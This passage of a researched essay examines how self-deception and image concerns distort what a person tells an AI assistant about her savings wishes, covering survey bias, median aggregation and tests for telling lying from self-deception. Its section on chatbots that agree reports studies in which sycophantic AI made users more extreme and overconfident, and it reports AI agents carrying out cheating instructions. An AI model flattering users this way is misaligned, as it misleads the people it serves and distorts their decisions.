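If Christiano is right, an assistant that was better at detecting insincerity could make the problem worse, because false claims would then work only if the people making them believed them. Nobody has tested this properly. Schwardmann and van der Weele taught some employers to spot lies, but the contestants didn't know about the training, so they had no reason to adjust their beliefs in response.

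Ana would have the strongest incentive to deceive herself about her older selves. If she were certain that they also wanted 6%, the assistant would have no disagreement to settle.

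## Distorted reports to surveys and AI systems

When Ana's assistant asks what she wants, it often learns only what she says she would do. Economists collect such statements to value things that aren't sold in shops, such as clean rivers. They ask people how much they would pay and, where they can, compare the answers with what people pay when the money is real. They call the difference hypothetical bias.

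People usually overstate how much they would pay for something. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analyzed 131 studies and found that people said they would pay about twice what they really would, according to Ohio State University's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* pooled 159 comparisons from 50 papers and puts the average at 3.2 times. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) found a much smaller average bias of 21% for consumer goods. A few studies with very large gaps pull such averages up, so the typical gap is smaller.

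A wish to please the interviewer could produce some of this bias, but *Self-image and valuation of moral goods* (Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, 2012) argues that self-image largely explains why the bias is sometimes very large and sometimes absent. That fits the paper's finding that people exaggerated what they would give to the conservation charity WWF but not what they would pay for a restaurant voucher. Saying that you would give to wildlife makes you feel generous without spending anything, whereas saying that you would pay a lot for dinner doesn't suggest anything good about your character.

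Real payments may be inflated too. *Self-Image and Valuation of Moral Goods* (2011), an earlier version of the paper, reports evidence that people value the moral good more inside an experiment than outside it, even when they pay. A still earlier version, Svedsäter and Johansson-Stenman's *SELF IMAGE AND CHOICE EXPERIMENTS* (2003), also reports that the order of the questions matters. People valued WWF campaigns most when the choices were hypothetical, less when they made real choices after hypothetical ones, and least when they made real choices from the start. The study's model assumes that people like to see themselves as honest and consistent, so a generous statement gives them a reason to be generous later.

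If Ana responds the same way, telling her assistant that she wants to save 15% could lead her to save more than she would have if it had never asked. Her later saving would make her original statement look more accurate than it was.

The wish to impress an audience does not seem to explain the whole gap between what people say they would give and what they actually give. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman ran a field experiment at a national park in Costa Rica, in which some people made real donations and others only said what they would give. The stated donations were substantially higher. Anonymity changed the real and stated donations by about the same amount. If people had exaggerated mainly to impress someone, it should have changed the stated donations more. But people do not always overstate on moral subjects, since at least one experiment on donations to environmental projects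 found no overstatement.

Warning people about hypothetical bias can change some of their answers. In *Do we say what we do*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) asked 651 people to choose between organ transplant policies that differed in cost, lives saved and quality of life. Some first read a text that explained hypothetical bias and asked them to choose as if the situation were real. Those who read it put a lower value on saving lives than those who didn't, but about the same value on quality of life. Nobody paid for a transplant policy, so we can't tell whether the lower value was closer to the truth.

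### One question or a list of prices

The form of a question also affects how much people gain by flattering themselves. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of finding out what people would give up for a good cause. A direct question offers one choice between making the donation and taking a fixed sum of money. A price list asks for the same choice at many sums, and the researchers then draw one sum at random and carry out the person's choice for it. In the model, someone unconcerned with their image would reveal the same preferences either way.

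In the paper's hypothetical example, Alice cares a lot about the cause, and Bob cares less but wants to look as generous as Alice, to himself or to others. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that making the donation is worth €120 to Alice and €20 to Bob, and that the list runs from €0 to €200 with every sum equally likely.

If giving the same answer as Alice is worth €12 to Bob, he will exaggerate only when asked directly. Offered €30, he donates, because donating loses him only €10. To match Alice on the list, he would have to turn down every sum up to €120, as she does. There is a 50% chance that the draw falls between €20 and €120, where he would lose €50 on average, so copying her would cost him an average of €25 overall, and he answers honestly instead. Bénabou and colleagues call this the discouragement effect, and it makes the direct question the more biased method when image concerns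 are weak.

If matching Alice is worth €100 to Bob, the order reverses. Refusing a direct offer of €150 would cost him €130, so he takes the money. On the list, he can refuse every sum up to €200, which looks as virtuous as anyone can look. This costs him only €81 on average, because the draw exceeds €20 nine times in ten, by an average of €90 when it does. Refusing a large sum on a list is cheap because the sum he gives up will usually be smaller (the cheap-act effect). Someone who refuses only up to a limit may also get the money, if the draw lands above that limit (the cheap-talk effect).

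The economists tested the model on 697 people in Bonn. Participants could take €100 or have €350 donated to treat five tuberculosis patients in India, which would save one life on average. One group made this single choice, and another made the same choice for a list of amounts from €0 to €200. In the private condition, even the experimenter could not connect choices with names. In the public condition, participants knew they would have to read their choices aloud to a three-person committee.

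| Chose to save a life over taking €100 | Direct question | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| Public | 62.5% | 71.9% |

The direct question produced more donations in private and the price list produced more in public, as the model predicts, but neither difference was quite statistically significant (p = 0.065 and p = 0.070). The evidence is stronger that an audience affects the results of the two methods differently, since making the choice public raised donations by 23.6 percentage points with the list and 3.7 with the direct question. In a separate experiment, 366 people chose between €10 and a voucher for the university shop, a choice that has little to do with character. The share choosing the voucher did not differ significantly between the direct question (25.3%) and the list (29.8%).

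The public condition is evidence about impression management. The private condition is closer to self-signaling, although participants knew that an anonymous partner would see their choices. The experiment shows which method produced more donations. The claim that the extra donations were exaggerated depends on the model, because nobody knows how many people would have donated with no image at stake.

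With the list, 26.4% of people in private and 43.8% in public refused every sum, as if no amount of money could justify letting someone die. The increase suggests that some refusals that seem principled depend on whether the choice is public. If Ana tells her assistant that she would never touch her pension savings, she may be describing a firm wish, or, like Bob, she may be refusing offers that will probably never come.

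### Flattering oneself and flattering others

Psychologists have had the same trouble with personality questionnaires. In *Two-Component Models of Socially Desirable Responding* (1984), Delroy Paulhus separated impression management from what he later called self-deceptive enhancement, the habit of describing oneself honestly but too positively. Earlier researchers had measured the two together.

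His questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, measures each habit with 20 statements. People score high on self-deceptive enhancement if they firmly claim, for example, that they never regret their decisions, and high on impression management if they claim never to swear or drop litter. Few people can truthfully make such claims. Anyone who drops litter presumably knows it, so a false denial is more likely to be meant to impress others. Paulhus found that impression management scores rose more than self-deception scores when people answered in public instead of anonymously, which supports separating the two.

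The weakness of such scales is that a few people really don't swear or drop litter. In *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* (2015), Zettler and colleagues gave people a chance to cheat for money, and those with high impression management scores cheated less. If the scores mainly identified people who fake their answers, high scorers should have cheated more. The other scale has a similar problem, because someone who claims to be a good judge of character may be one. Researchers need some outside fact to tell whether a high score comes from exaggerated answers or accurate ones.

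In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports?* (2016), the sociologists Philip Brenner and John DeLamater compared people's reports of their exercise with entry records from recreation facilities. Respondents to a web survey overreported their exercise even though there was no interviewer to impress. For the next five days, the same people sent text messages about their main activities. Only some of them knew that the study was about exercise. The messages from people who didn't know gave an unbiased measure of how much they exercised. The messages from those who did know were biased again, which the researchers attribute to people reacting to being studied.

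Brenner and DeLamater think that people asked "How often do you exercise?" partly answer whether they are the sort of person who exercises. An earlier study of theirs supports this by linking overreporting to how important exercise was to the respondent's identity. Impression management is still a possible explanation, since people know that someone will read their web survey answers, but it doesn't easily explain why the bias disappeared from text messages that researchers would also read.

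By the same logic, Ana might describe her spending accurately when telling her assistant about her week, but inaccurately when it asks how careful she is with money.

### What people say they want from an AI system

Some recent studies compare what people tell AI systems, or the companies that design them, with other evidence about the same people. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) asked 50 people who regularly handle email at work when they would want an AI system to draft a reply. The team wrote 16 scenarios that varied in how urgent the email was, how much effort a reply would take, how important the sender was and whether the request was routine. Each participant saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose which email they would rather have help with, for a total of 750 comparisons. Participants then ranked the four features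 by how much each had influenced their choices.

Participants gave urgency the highest average rank (2.06), just ahead of effort (2.18). But urgency had almost no correlation with which emails they preferred to have drafted, while effort had a correlation of about 0.6. The researchers then tried to predict the choices with three sets of weights.

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Choices predicted correctly |
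|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Participants' own account of their preferences was thus slightly less useful than no account at all. But the differences are small, and the weights in the last row have an advantage because the researchers derived them from the same comparisons they used them to predict. Lai and colleagues call the result a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong given that participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency. Urgency could also have mattered to individuals without showing up in the average, if it made some people want help and others prefer to reply themselves.

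The researchers offer two explanations. Participants may have been protecting their image as capable workers, since asking for help with deadlines sounds more professional than asking for help to avoid hard thinking. Alternatively, urgent emails may come to mind more easily because they are stressful. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave right after a choice, but 66% of participants mentioned it when looking back at the end. Either explanation could account for that increase, and the study tested neither. People who were uncomfortable with AI misjudged their preferences most, which fits the first explanation somewhat better, since they may have felt more need to justify wanting help.

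The choices were also hypothetical. Participants imagined being a project manager, and nobody received a draft or had to send one. The study therefore compares two kinds of report, and neither might match what people want when a real email arrives.

### A self-description and ninety days of messages

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) asked 20 employees of one large organization to rate their own communication style at work on 92 items, such as how much they talk or how carefully they structure what they say. A language model rated the same people on the same items after reading 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chats. The two ratings differed by an average of 1.39 points on a five-point scale.

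The AI ratings were often more flattering than the employees' self-ratings. They were 1.69 points higher for precision and 0.99 points higher for expressiveness, and they were lower for verbal aggression and for manipulating other people's impressions of oneself. This was partly because the system gave a low score by default when it found no examples of a trait. An employee whose bad temper never showed in work chats would therefore get a low score for verbal aggression.

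The employees then reviewed the AI ratings alongside the messages they were based on. In 73 of 411 trait reviews (17.7%), they changed their own rating, either to the AI score or to something in between. In 142 others, they rejected the AI score. Several employees decided they had been too hard on themselves. One, who had said they seldom made people laugh, thanked the AI for the correction after seeing the examples.

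Shang and colleagues treat some of these changes as corrections of biased self-ratings, and some probably were. But learning that you are funnier than you thought is also good news, and people may accept good news too easily. The record isn't a neutral measure either, because people edit what they write at work. One participant said that their structured style was "about how I want to be presented" and not who they really were. If Ana's assistant infers her wishes from messages that her husband or her employer also reads, it will also pick up how she wants to appear to them.

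In a second test, the employees ranked replies that a model had written for them for ten workplace situations, without knowing how it had produced each one. They put the reply based on the AI profile first 42.5% of the time, a generic reply 32.5% and the reply based on their own ratings 25.0%. The AI profile had an advantage because that version also included examples from the person's real messages. Even so, as with Lai and colleagues' email weights, a system that used people's descriptions of themselves did no better than one that ignored them.

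### Vague instructions

A person can also keep an unflattering wish out of a report by leaving the details to the machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a standard test of honesty. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and reported them, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways:

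- They wrote a rule stating which number to report for each result.
- They chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine: an honest one, one with some cheating, or one that always reported a 6.
- They set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, about 95% of people were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. That share fell to about 75% with explicit rules, about half with training examples, and only 12% to 16% with the dial. The results were almost the same in a second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

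Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them profit without stating a lie. In the self-signaling model, a rule that reports every 2 as a 6 is clear evidence about the person who wrote it, whereas setting a dial halfway toward profit could mean several things. People who decline free information about the harm they might cause keep their motives similarly ambiguous.

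Several of the team's other results fit this explanation less well. Honesty unexpectedly fell by 20 points even with explicit rules, which leave no room for deniability. Having someone or something else do the reporting seems to reduce honesty by itself. The team also predicted that more people would choose to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half did so with every method, so participants took advantage of vague instructions when they had them but did not seek them out.

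When participants wrote free-form instructions for an AI agent or a human one, they could be as vague as they liked, but only about 25% asked for cheating by their own account, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent human readers put the share at 40%, mostly because they saw partial cheating where the writers had not, although a language model's ratings matched the writers' own. The dial may have produced so much dishonesty partly because it presented profit as a legitimate goal, or because people unsure what a middle setting meant could choose it without intending to cheat. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions in every study and found no clear pattern, so nobody has directly shown that vagueness protected anyone's self-image.

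The experiments involved a few cents, and it was clear what honesty required. Ana's case is less clear-cut, because she isn't cheating anyone by wanting to save 6%. But she might still prefer telling her assistant to "be sensible about the future without overdoing it" to telling it that her older selves will have to manage on less. The first instruction could lead to the same savings rate without her having to hear herself ask for it. If the assistant filled in the details, it would then be acting on a wish she had not stated and might not admit to.

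### Chatbots that agree

An assistant also replies to what people say about themselves, and the reply can change what they believe. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots about political topics. Some of the chatbots agreed with the user and others disagreed. Agreement made people's views more extreme and increased their certainty that they were right, while disagreement did the opposite.

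After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people were also more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. They enjoyed these conversations more and tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased. The researchers attributed the extra certainty mainly to the one-sided facts the chatbots supplied, and the enjoyment mainly to the chatbots' warmth. If they are right, an assistant could be friendly to Ana without making her overconfident, as long as it also told her about the evidence on the other side.

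*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found a similar effect in more personal conversations. Its two experiments included 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering response became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering responses as better and were more willing to use the system again.

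Neither team asked people what they wanted over a lifetime or followed them for years, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts or extends to wishes about saving. The experiments do show that a short exchange can change how certain people are about themselves. Suppose Ana says she has always been relaxed about money, and her assistant agrees and mentions only the years when she was. When it asks her next month, she may say the same thing with more conviction. If it then gives her answer more weight because she sounds sure, it will be treating its own agreement as evidence of what she wants.

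## Effects on a decision that combines present, past and future wishes

The harm from a distorted report depends partly on the aggregation rule. Ana's assistant has five savings rates to combine: the 10% she wanted in the past, the 6% she wants now, and the 14%, 16% and 20% she will want later. If it knew all five, it could take their mean, which is 13.2%, or their median (the middle figure in order), which is 14%. The two rules give similar results when the reports are true, but a false report can change one result much more than the other.

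### Why a lie about the present fails under the median

Suppose Ana tells the truth about her other selves but says that she now wants to save 0%, hoping to bring the rate down. Her lie lowers the mean to 12%, which is closer to the 6% she actually wants. The median stays at 14%, because her figure was already below the middle one and lowering it further doesn't change which figure is in the middle. She could move the median only by naming a rate above 14%, which would take the result further from what she wants.

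A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their wishes, whatever the others report. Few rules have this property. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory shows that if voters can rank three or more options in any order, and every option can win, the only strategy-proof rule is to let one voter decide everything.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, avoided this conclusion by allowing voters to have only single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each voter has one favorite point, the peak, and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Ana's peak is 6%, so she prefers 8% to 10% and 4% to 2%.

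Moulin looked for rules that use only voters' peaks and are strategy-proof, anonymous (they treat all voters alike) and efficient (they never choose an option if another would suit someone better and nobody worse). Every such rule takes the median of the voters' peaks and a smaller number of fixed ballots, which the designer fills in beforehand. Taking the mean is not strategy-proof, because anyone whose peak is away from the mean can move it closer to their peak by exaggerating.

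With five time-slices, the assistant could add up to four fixed ballots, which economists call phantom voters. Two at 0% and two at 100% would cancel out and leave the median at 14%. Four at 10% would make the result 10%, and it would rise above that only if the wishes of all five time-slices were higher. The assistant could use such ballots to protect a cautious default without giving Ana a reason to lie about her present wish.

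To count the present self more than the others, an assistant has to give up anonymity. It could give present Ana three votes and each of her other selves one. The seven ballots would then be 6, 6, 6, 10, 14, 16 and 20, with a median of 10%, and she would still gain nothing by lying about her own peak. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects Moulin's rules to a broader family that economists describe using winning coalitions, groups of voters with enough influence to move the result their way. Here, present Ana and any one of her other selves form a winning coalition.

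These results don't cover every wish. Ana might think that saving is worthwhile only if she does it properly, and so prefer both 0% and 20% to 10%, which would give her preferences two peaks. Moulin also expected the result to be difficult to extend to decisions with two dimensions. Jennings and colleagues cover several dimensions when preferences are separable, meaning that the best choice on one question doesn't depend on the answer to another. Ana's preferences about her savings rate and working hours probably aren't separable, since she can afford to save more if she works more.

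### One person fills in all the ballots

Moulin's voters each report only their own peak, but Ana reports all five. She can bring the median down to exactly 6% with two lies, by saying that her past self and the first of her later selves also wanted 6%. The ballots are then 6, 6, 6, 16 and 20. The same two lies would lower the mean only to 10.8%. The median is harder to manipulate than the mean when Ana can misreport only her present wish, but easier when she can also lie about her other selves.

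A motivated belief can have the same effect without a lie. Suppose Ana correctly reports that she now wants 6%, sincerely remembers wanting 7%, and sincerely expects to want 8%, 9% and 12%. The median of her reports is 8%, six points below the median of her true wishes, and the mean is 8.4%, 4.8 points below the true mean.

Most of this damage comes from her forecasts. If only her memory were wrong, the ballots would be 6, 7, 14, 16 and 20, and the median would still be 14%. If only her forecasts were wrong, the median would be 9%. The assistant also has a harder time checking her forecasts, because it may have old conversations to compare with her memory but has no record of what she will want later.

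These figures assume a strong bias. For a milder case, suppose that Ana's memory is as inaccurate as the average in the Kenyan survey, so she recalls wanting 7.5%, and that her forecasts fall about two-fifths short of the true change, as they did for the office workers who chose snacks just after eating. She would expect to want 10.8%, 12% and 14.4%, and the median would be 10.8%. Nobody knows whether errors about family size or next week's snack carry over to retirement saving, but a moderate bias is enough to change the result by several points.

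One wrong figure has little effect on the median. As long as Ana's other four reports are true, nothing she says about her present wish can move the result below 14% or above 16%. The median can move much further when several figures are wrong in the same direction, as happens when a person remembers her past self and imagines her future self as more like her present self than they are.

Strategy-proofness cannot help with this, because Ana already says what she believes. In Moulin's model, voters know their own peaks, but Ana is wrong about four of the five she reports.

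### When the ballot is its own reward

Suppose that Ana is right about her past and later selves but, to feel prudent, says her present self wants to save 15%. The ballots are then 10%, 14%, 15%, 16% and 20%, and both the mean and the median are 15%. Under either rule, her answer moves the result away from the 6% she really wants.

Someone who cared only about the savings rate would never misreport her wish like this. Under the median rule, Ana could have got a rate closer to her wish by telling the truth. Strategy-proofness guarantees only that a true report brings a voter the best *outcome* she can get. In the self-signaling model, Ana also gets diagnostic utility from the report itself, which can be worth more to her than the point she loses on the rate.

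An assistant that adjusts for strategic lies would make the error worse. Suppose it has learned that people who want to save 6% tend to say 0% when they know higher figures will count too, so it adds six points to whatever Ana says about the present. It reads her 15% as 21%. The median becomes 16%, two points above the true median instead of one, and the mean becomes 16.2%, three points above the true mean instead of 1.8. With the median, the assistant had no reason to expect this kind of lie.

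The correction would have worked perfectly on someone who lied and said 0%. It fails here because Ana's motive raises her report instead of lowering it. Correcting her present wish would not have repaired the damage from her motivated beliefs either, because in that case her present wish was the only figure she had right.

### A smaller vote makes flattery cheaper

Counting the other selves also changes how much Ana loses by flattering herself. In the example with two types of saver, a reluctant saver who said 15% instead of 6% lost 3 units of utility if the assistant did as she said, or a third of a unit for each percentage point. At the same rate, Ana loses much less when her report is one of five.

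| Rule | Rate if she says 6% | Rate if she says 15% | Loss from inflating | λ above which she starts to inflate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She alone decides | 6% | 15% | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Median, with three votes for the present | 10% | 15% | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 13.2% | 15% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Median | 14% | 15% | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The last column gives the weight on good news, λ, at which the pleasure of being taken for a keen saver equals the loss. (As in the earlier example, that news is worth 10λ to someone who takes her words at face value. Someone who discounts starts to inflate at the same point but may do so only some of the time.)

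If Ana's λ is 0.25, she tells the truth when she alone decides, because inflating her answer would gain her 2.5 and lose her 3. Under the ordinary median, inflating it would lose her only 0.33, so she says 15%. Her character and wishes are the same in both cases. She is less truthful under the median because the assistant also counts her other selves' wishes.

Some flattery doesn't affect the median. For example, Ana could say 14% instead of 6% and the result would be the same. But the assistant would then have a false record of her present wish, which could mislead it in a later decision that used a different rule.

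Giving the present self more votes increases the loss from flattery, but flattery also does more damage when it happens anyway. With three votes, Ana's exaggeration raises the rate by five points, compared with one point under the ordinary median. At a λ of 0.25, the loss of 1.67 would not stop her from exaggerating if she took her own words at face value. So an assistant cannot assume that giving more weight to a person's present wishes will improve the decision, even if it makes her reports more accurate.

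The number of time-slices matters too, although there is no natural way to choose it. If the assistant takes the mean of n time-slices, Ana loses 3/n by exaggerating. She would lose 0.6 with five slices, but only 0.1 if the assistant divided her life into 30 years, and then almost any wish to feel prudent would make her exaggerate.

### Evidence from voting

Nobody has tested this prediction with an assistant that combines a person's wishes over time, but elections raise a similar problem. A single vote in a large election almost never decides the result, so people can vote for whatever makes them feel good with little risk of changing the outcome. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) defines voting as expressive if people get utility from the act of supporting an option, whether or not their vote affects the outcome. Under the low-cost theory of expressive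 voting, people should vote more expressively when their vote is less likely to matter.

In Quattrone and Tversky's voter study, more students said they would vote when they could see their vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an anonymous set of student notes, describes the scenario. Students imagined supporting one of two parties, each with 4 million supporters, in a country that also had 4 million independents. Some read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout among its own supporters would win. A student's own decision was evidence about the result only in the second case.

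One objection in the notes is that people may not do in a real election what they say on a hypothetical questionnaire. This matters less here, because an assistant has only what people say. A bigger limitation is that the study varied what a vote would indicate, not how much it counted, so it cannot show that Ana will exaggerate more when her answer counts for less.

Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) argue in *Moral Bias in Large Elections* that an option voters see as morally better is more likely to win in a large election than in a small one, even if the mix of preferences among voters is the same. As each voter becomes less likely to decide the result, self-interest matters less compared with the satisfaction of voting ethically. The people who vote are also increasingly those who get the most satisfaction from voting ethically. Their experimental results were consistent with this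 argument.

The point about turnout might also apply to Ana. If she can skip her assistant's questions about saving, she may answer them mostly on days when she feels prudent. The assistant would then get a biased sample of her moods, even if each answer was true when she gave it.

In *Counting on My Vote Not Counting*, Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu studied committees that vote on a proposal some members may consider ethical. Members enjoy voting for it, but everyone loses something if it passes. Their model predicts more votes in favor when the committee is larger or the proposal needs a bigger majority, because each vote is then less likely to decide the outcome. A laboratory experiment that presented the proposal as a charitable donation supported the model. Dividing Ana's life into more time-slices, like enlarging the committee, makes each slice's vote less likely to decide the outcome.

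Such votes are a closer match for Ana's report if people cast them to protect their self-image. Borah (2019), in *Voting Expressively*, theorizes that people vote expressively because they want to be able to interpret their own choices as moral. But the same behavior could come from a wish to impress others, or from a real concern for the cause that is too weak to justify a large personal sacrifice. A voter with that weak but real concern isn't misreporting anything. If Ana has a mild but real wish to be more careful with money, her 15% exaggerates a wish she does have.

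The evidence as a whole is weaker than these studies suggest. Tyran and Wagner reviewed experiments on expressive voting and called the support for the low-cost theory mixed. In the experiment with gifts that might never take effect, Grossman (2015, *Self-signaling and social-signaling in giving*) found stronger evidence that people were trying to look good to others than that they were signaling to themselves. If that holds for what people tell assistants, a smaller vote may distort Ana's reports mainly when she thinks her husband will see them.

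Voting also differs from Ana's situation because a single vote has only a tiny chance of changing the result of an election. When an assistant takes the mean, Ana's report is certain to have a small effect, and saying 15% will make her save 1.8 percentage points more of her income. The expected cost can be the same in both cases, but she may find it easier to ignore a remote chance than a deduction she sees every month.

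The calculations also assume that Ana knows how much her answer counts. If she believes the assistant will simply do what she says, she will see as much downside to inflating her answer as if she alone decided, even though the assistant takes the median of five figures. Her answer might then become less accurate once the assistant explained its rule to her.

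## Telling self-deception from lying, error and real change

Suppose Ana tells her assistant that she wants to save 15%, but everything else it knows about her suggests 6%. She may be lying, flattering herself, reporting a belief that suits her, making a mistake or truthfully reporting a change of mind. Almost all the methods researchers use to tell these causes apart compare groups of people, and Bénabou and Henkel would like better measures for individuals. The assistant has to interpret one person's answers, though it can ask Ana many times over the years.

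### What each test separates

Making an answer private removes the motive to impress other people. If Ana says 15% when her husband can read the account and 8% when he can't, impression management probably explains most of the difference. Privacy would not remove a lie meant to influence the assistant, because the assistant still receives the answer. It would not remove self-signaling or motivated belief either, since Ana herself is the audience.

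She may also want to please the assistant. Bénabou and Henkel describe two ways experimenters check for this. They ask again later in a setting that seems unrelated, or they announce the expected answer and see whether people move toward it. Schneider (2022) told some participants that the researchers expected them to name a lower price for a product than they normally would, and it made no difference.

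If the assistant tells Ana that her answer won't affect the decision, she no longer has a strategic reason to lie, so if she was lying, her answer should become more truthful. If she is mistaken, holds a motivated belief or has changed her mind, she has no reason to answer differently. If she is self-signaling, her answer may become more flattering, as people's answers do when they say how much they would donate but will never have to pay. The test works only if Ana believes the assistant, and she won't believe it for long if it goes on to use her answer.

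A matched question has the same form and difficulty as the original but no bearing on self-image. In one experiment in *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2024), people did simple sums. According to Bénabou and Henkel, they made very few mistakes when a mistake would benefit one charity over another, but many more when it would benefit themselves at a charity's expense. People who can't add would have made mistakes in both cases. (In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister regenerated all the results from the original data, though they criticized the code as poorly annotated.) An assistant could ask Ana to recall both the savings rate she wanted five years ago and the mortgage rate she expected then. If she gets the mortgage rate right but inflates the savings rate, a poor memory for percentages is not a good explanation.

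Errors without a motive should also fall on both sides of the truth. The exception is projection bias, which pulls Ana's forecasts toward what she wants now. A lean in one direction can therefore show whether her errors have a motive only when the flattering answer and her present wish lie on opposite sides of the truth.

Paying for accuracy requires a correct answer to pay for, so it can test what Ana says she wanted in the past but not what she says she wants now. It separates people who could do better from people who can't. That is a different distinction from motivated and unmotivated, because a careless person improves with payment, while someone who has conveniently forgotten an old wish may not. (Experiments on memory for bad news and for family plans have gone both ways.)

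Comparing a report with earlier records or behavior usually reveals the gap, but what the person does afterwards is better evidence of its cause. If Ana has changed her mind, her spending should change too, and stay changed. If she misremembered a figure, she should accept the correction at once. Self-deception seems to give way more slowly. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, participants cheated on a test and then took their high scores as a sign of ability. Their inflated expectations faded gradually over two further tests on which they couldn't cheat, and another opportunity to cheat revived them. An honest person with firm opinions also adjusts slowly, so Ana's reluctance to accept one month's figures would be weak evidence of self-deception.

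The remaining test is to time the answer. The table sets out what each cause predicts for all seven tests.

| Test | Lying | Self-signaling | Motivated belief | Unmotivated error | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the answer private | Changes only if she was lying to other people | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Say that it won't affect the decision | Moves toward the truth | Same answer or a more flattering one | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
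| Ask a matched question with no bearing on self-image | Wrong if a lie would pay there too | Right | Right | Wrong about as often | Right |
| Look for errors that lean one way | Toward the decision she wants | Toward the flattering answer | Toward the flattering or convenient answer | Both ways, apart from projection bias | No error |
| Pay for accuracy | Improves if the payment exceeds the gain from lying | Improves if the payment exceeds the value of the good news | Improves in some experiments | Improves if she was careless | Same answer |
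| Compare with records and behavior | Conflict | Conflict, though behavior may later follow the report | Conflict, which she accepts slowly | Conflict, which she accepts quickly | Conflict with old records, agreement with new behavior |
| Time the answer | Usually slower | Normal or unusually fast | Normal | Normal, or slower if unsure | Normal |

Lying is the easiest cause to isolate. A real change of mind is hard to tell from a motivated belief, because Ana is sincere in both cases and most of the tests give the same result. The best evidence is whether her behavior changes over the following months, but the assistant has to set the rate today.

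### Why cues to lying fail when the speaker believes the statement

DePaulo and colleagues (2003) examined 158 possible outward signs of lying and found that most were unrelated to it and the rest were generally weak. Response time is a better sign in the laboratory. *Lying Takes Time* combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants and found that lies take longer than truthful answers. Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues found the same across 21 studies in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*. The usual explanation is that a liar has to hold back the truth while producing something else.

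The pattern is less regular in speech. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* reviews some studies in which liars paused longer than people telling the truth, and others in which they did not pause longer or answered faster. Some liars may answer quickly because they think it sounds honest.

All these cues depend on the speaker knowing the truth. If Ana believes that she wants to save 15%, she has none of the difficulties that von Hippel and Trivers say can give a liar away. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* compared self-deception with deception under the same experimental conditions, and the self-deceivers reported less mental effort. A perfect lie detector would correctly pass Ana because her statement matches her mistaken belief, and the detector doesn't check whether the belief is true.

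Asking her friends may not help either. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* reports that when students predicted their own and one another's grades, those who overrated themselves tended to be overrated by their classmates too.

Someone who only half believes a statement may still show signs of lying. In *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, people who received uncertain feedback about their performance still showed some of the skin responses and behavior associated with deception. The researchers suggest they were either telling a partial lie or deceiving themselves. If an assistant measured the same responses in Ana, either explanation could apply, or she could just be nervous about money.

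Timing might reveal more if the assistant knew how long an honest answer takes. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a stroke patient who seemed unaware of anything on his left. Researchers asked him whether a target was present. When there was none, he said so slowly and tentatively. When there was one on his left, he also said there was none, but much faster, about as fast as he detected targets on his right. If he had noticed nothing, he should have searched for as long as he did when there was no target. By analogy, Ana's quick "no, I never wanted to spend more" would be suspicious only if she took longer over equally easy questions that didn't touch her self-image. One patient with brain damage is weak evidence for this, and nobody has shown that the comparison works for wishes.

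### A worked example

Since no single test settles the matter, an assistant has to combine weak evidence. Suppose that Ana has said 15% in private, which makes impression management unlikely, and that the assistant considers four causes. For simplicity, "self-deception" here covers both self-signaling and motivated belief. The assistant then makes two observations:

- It told Ana that her next answer would not affect the decision, and she still said 15%.
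- Her report differs from what it expected in the flattering direction.

The numbers below are invented. Each of the two middle columns gives the probability of an observation if that cause is the true one.

| Cause | Starting probability | Report does not move | Flattering direction | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
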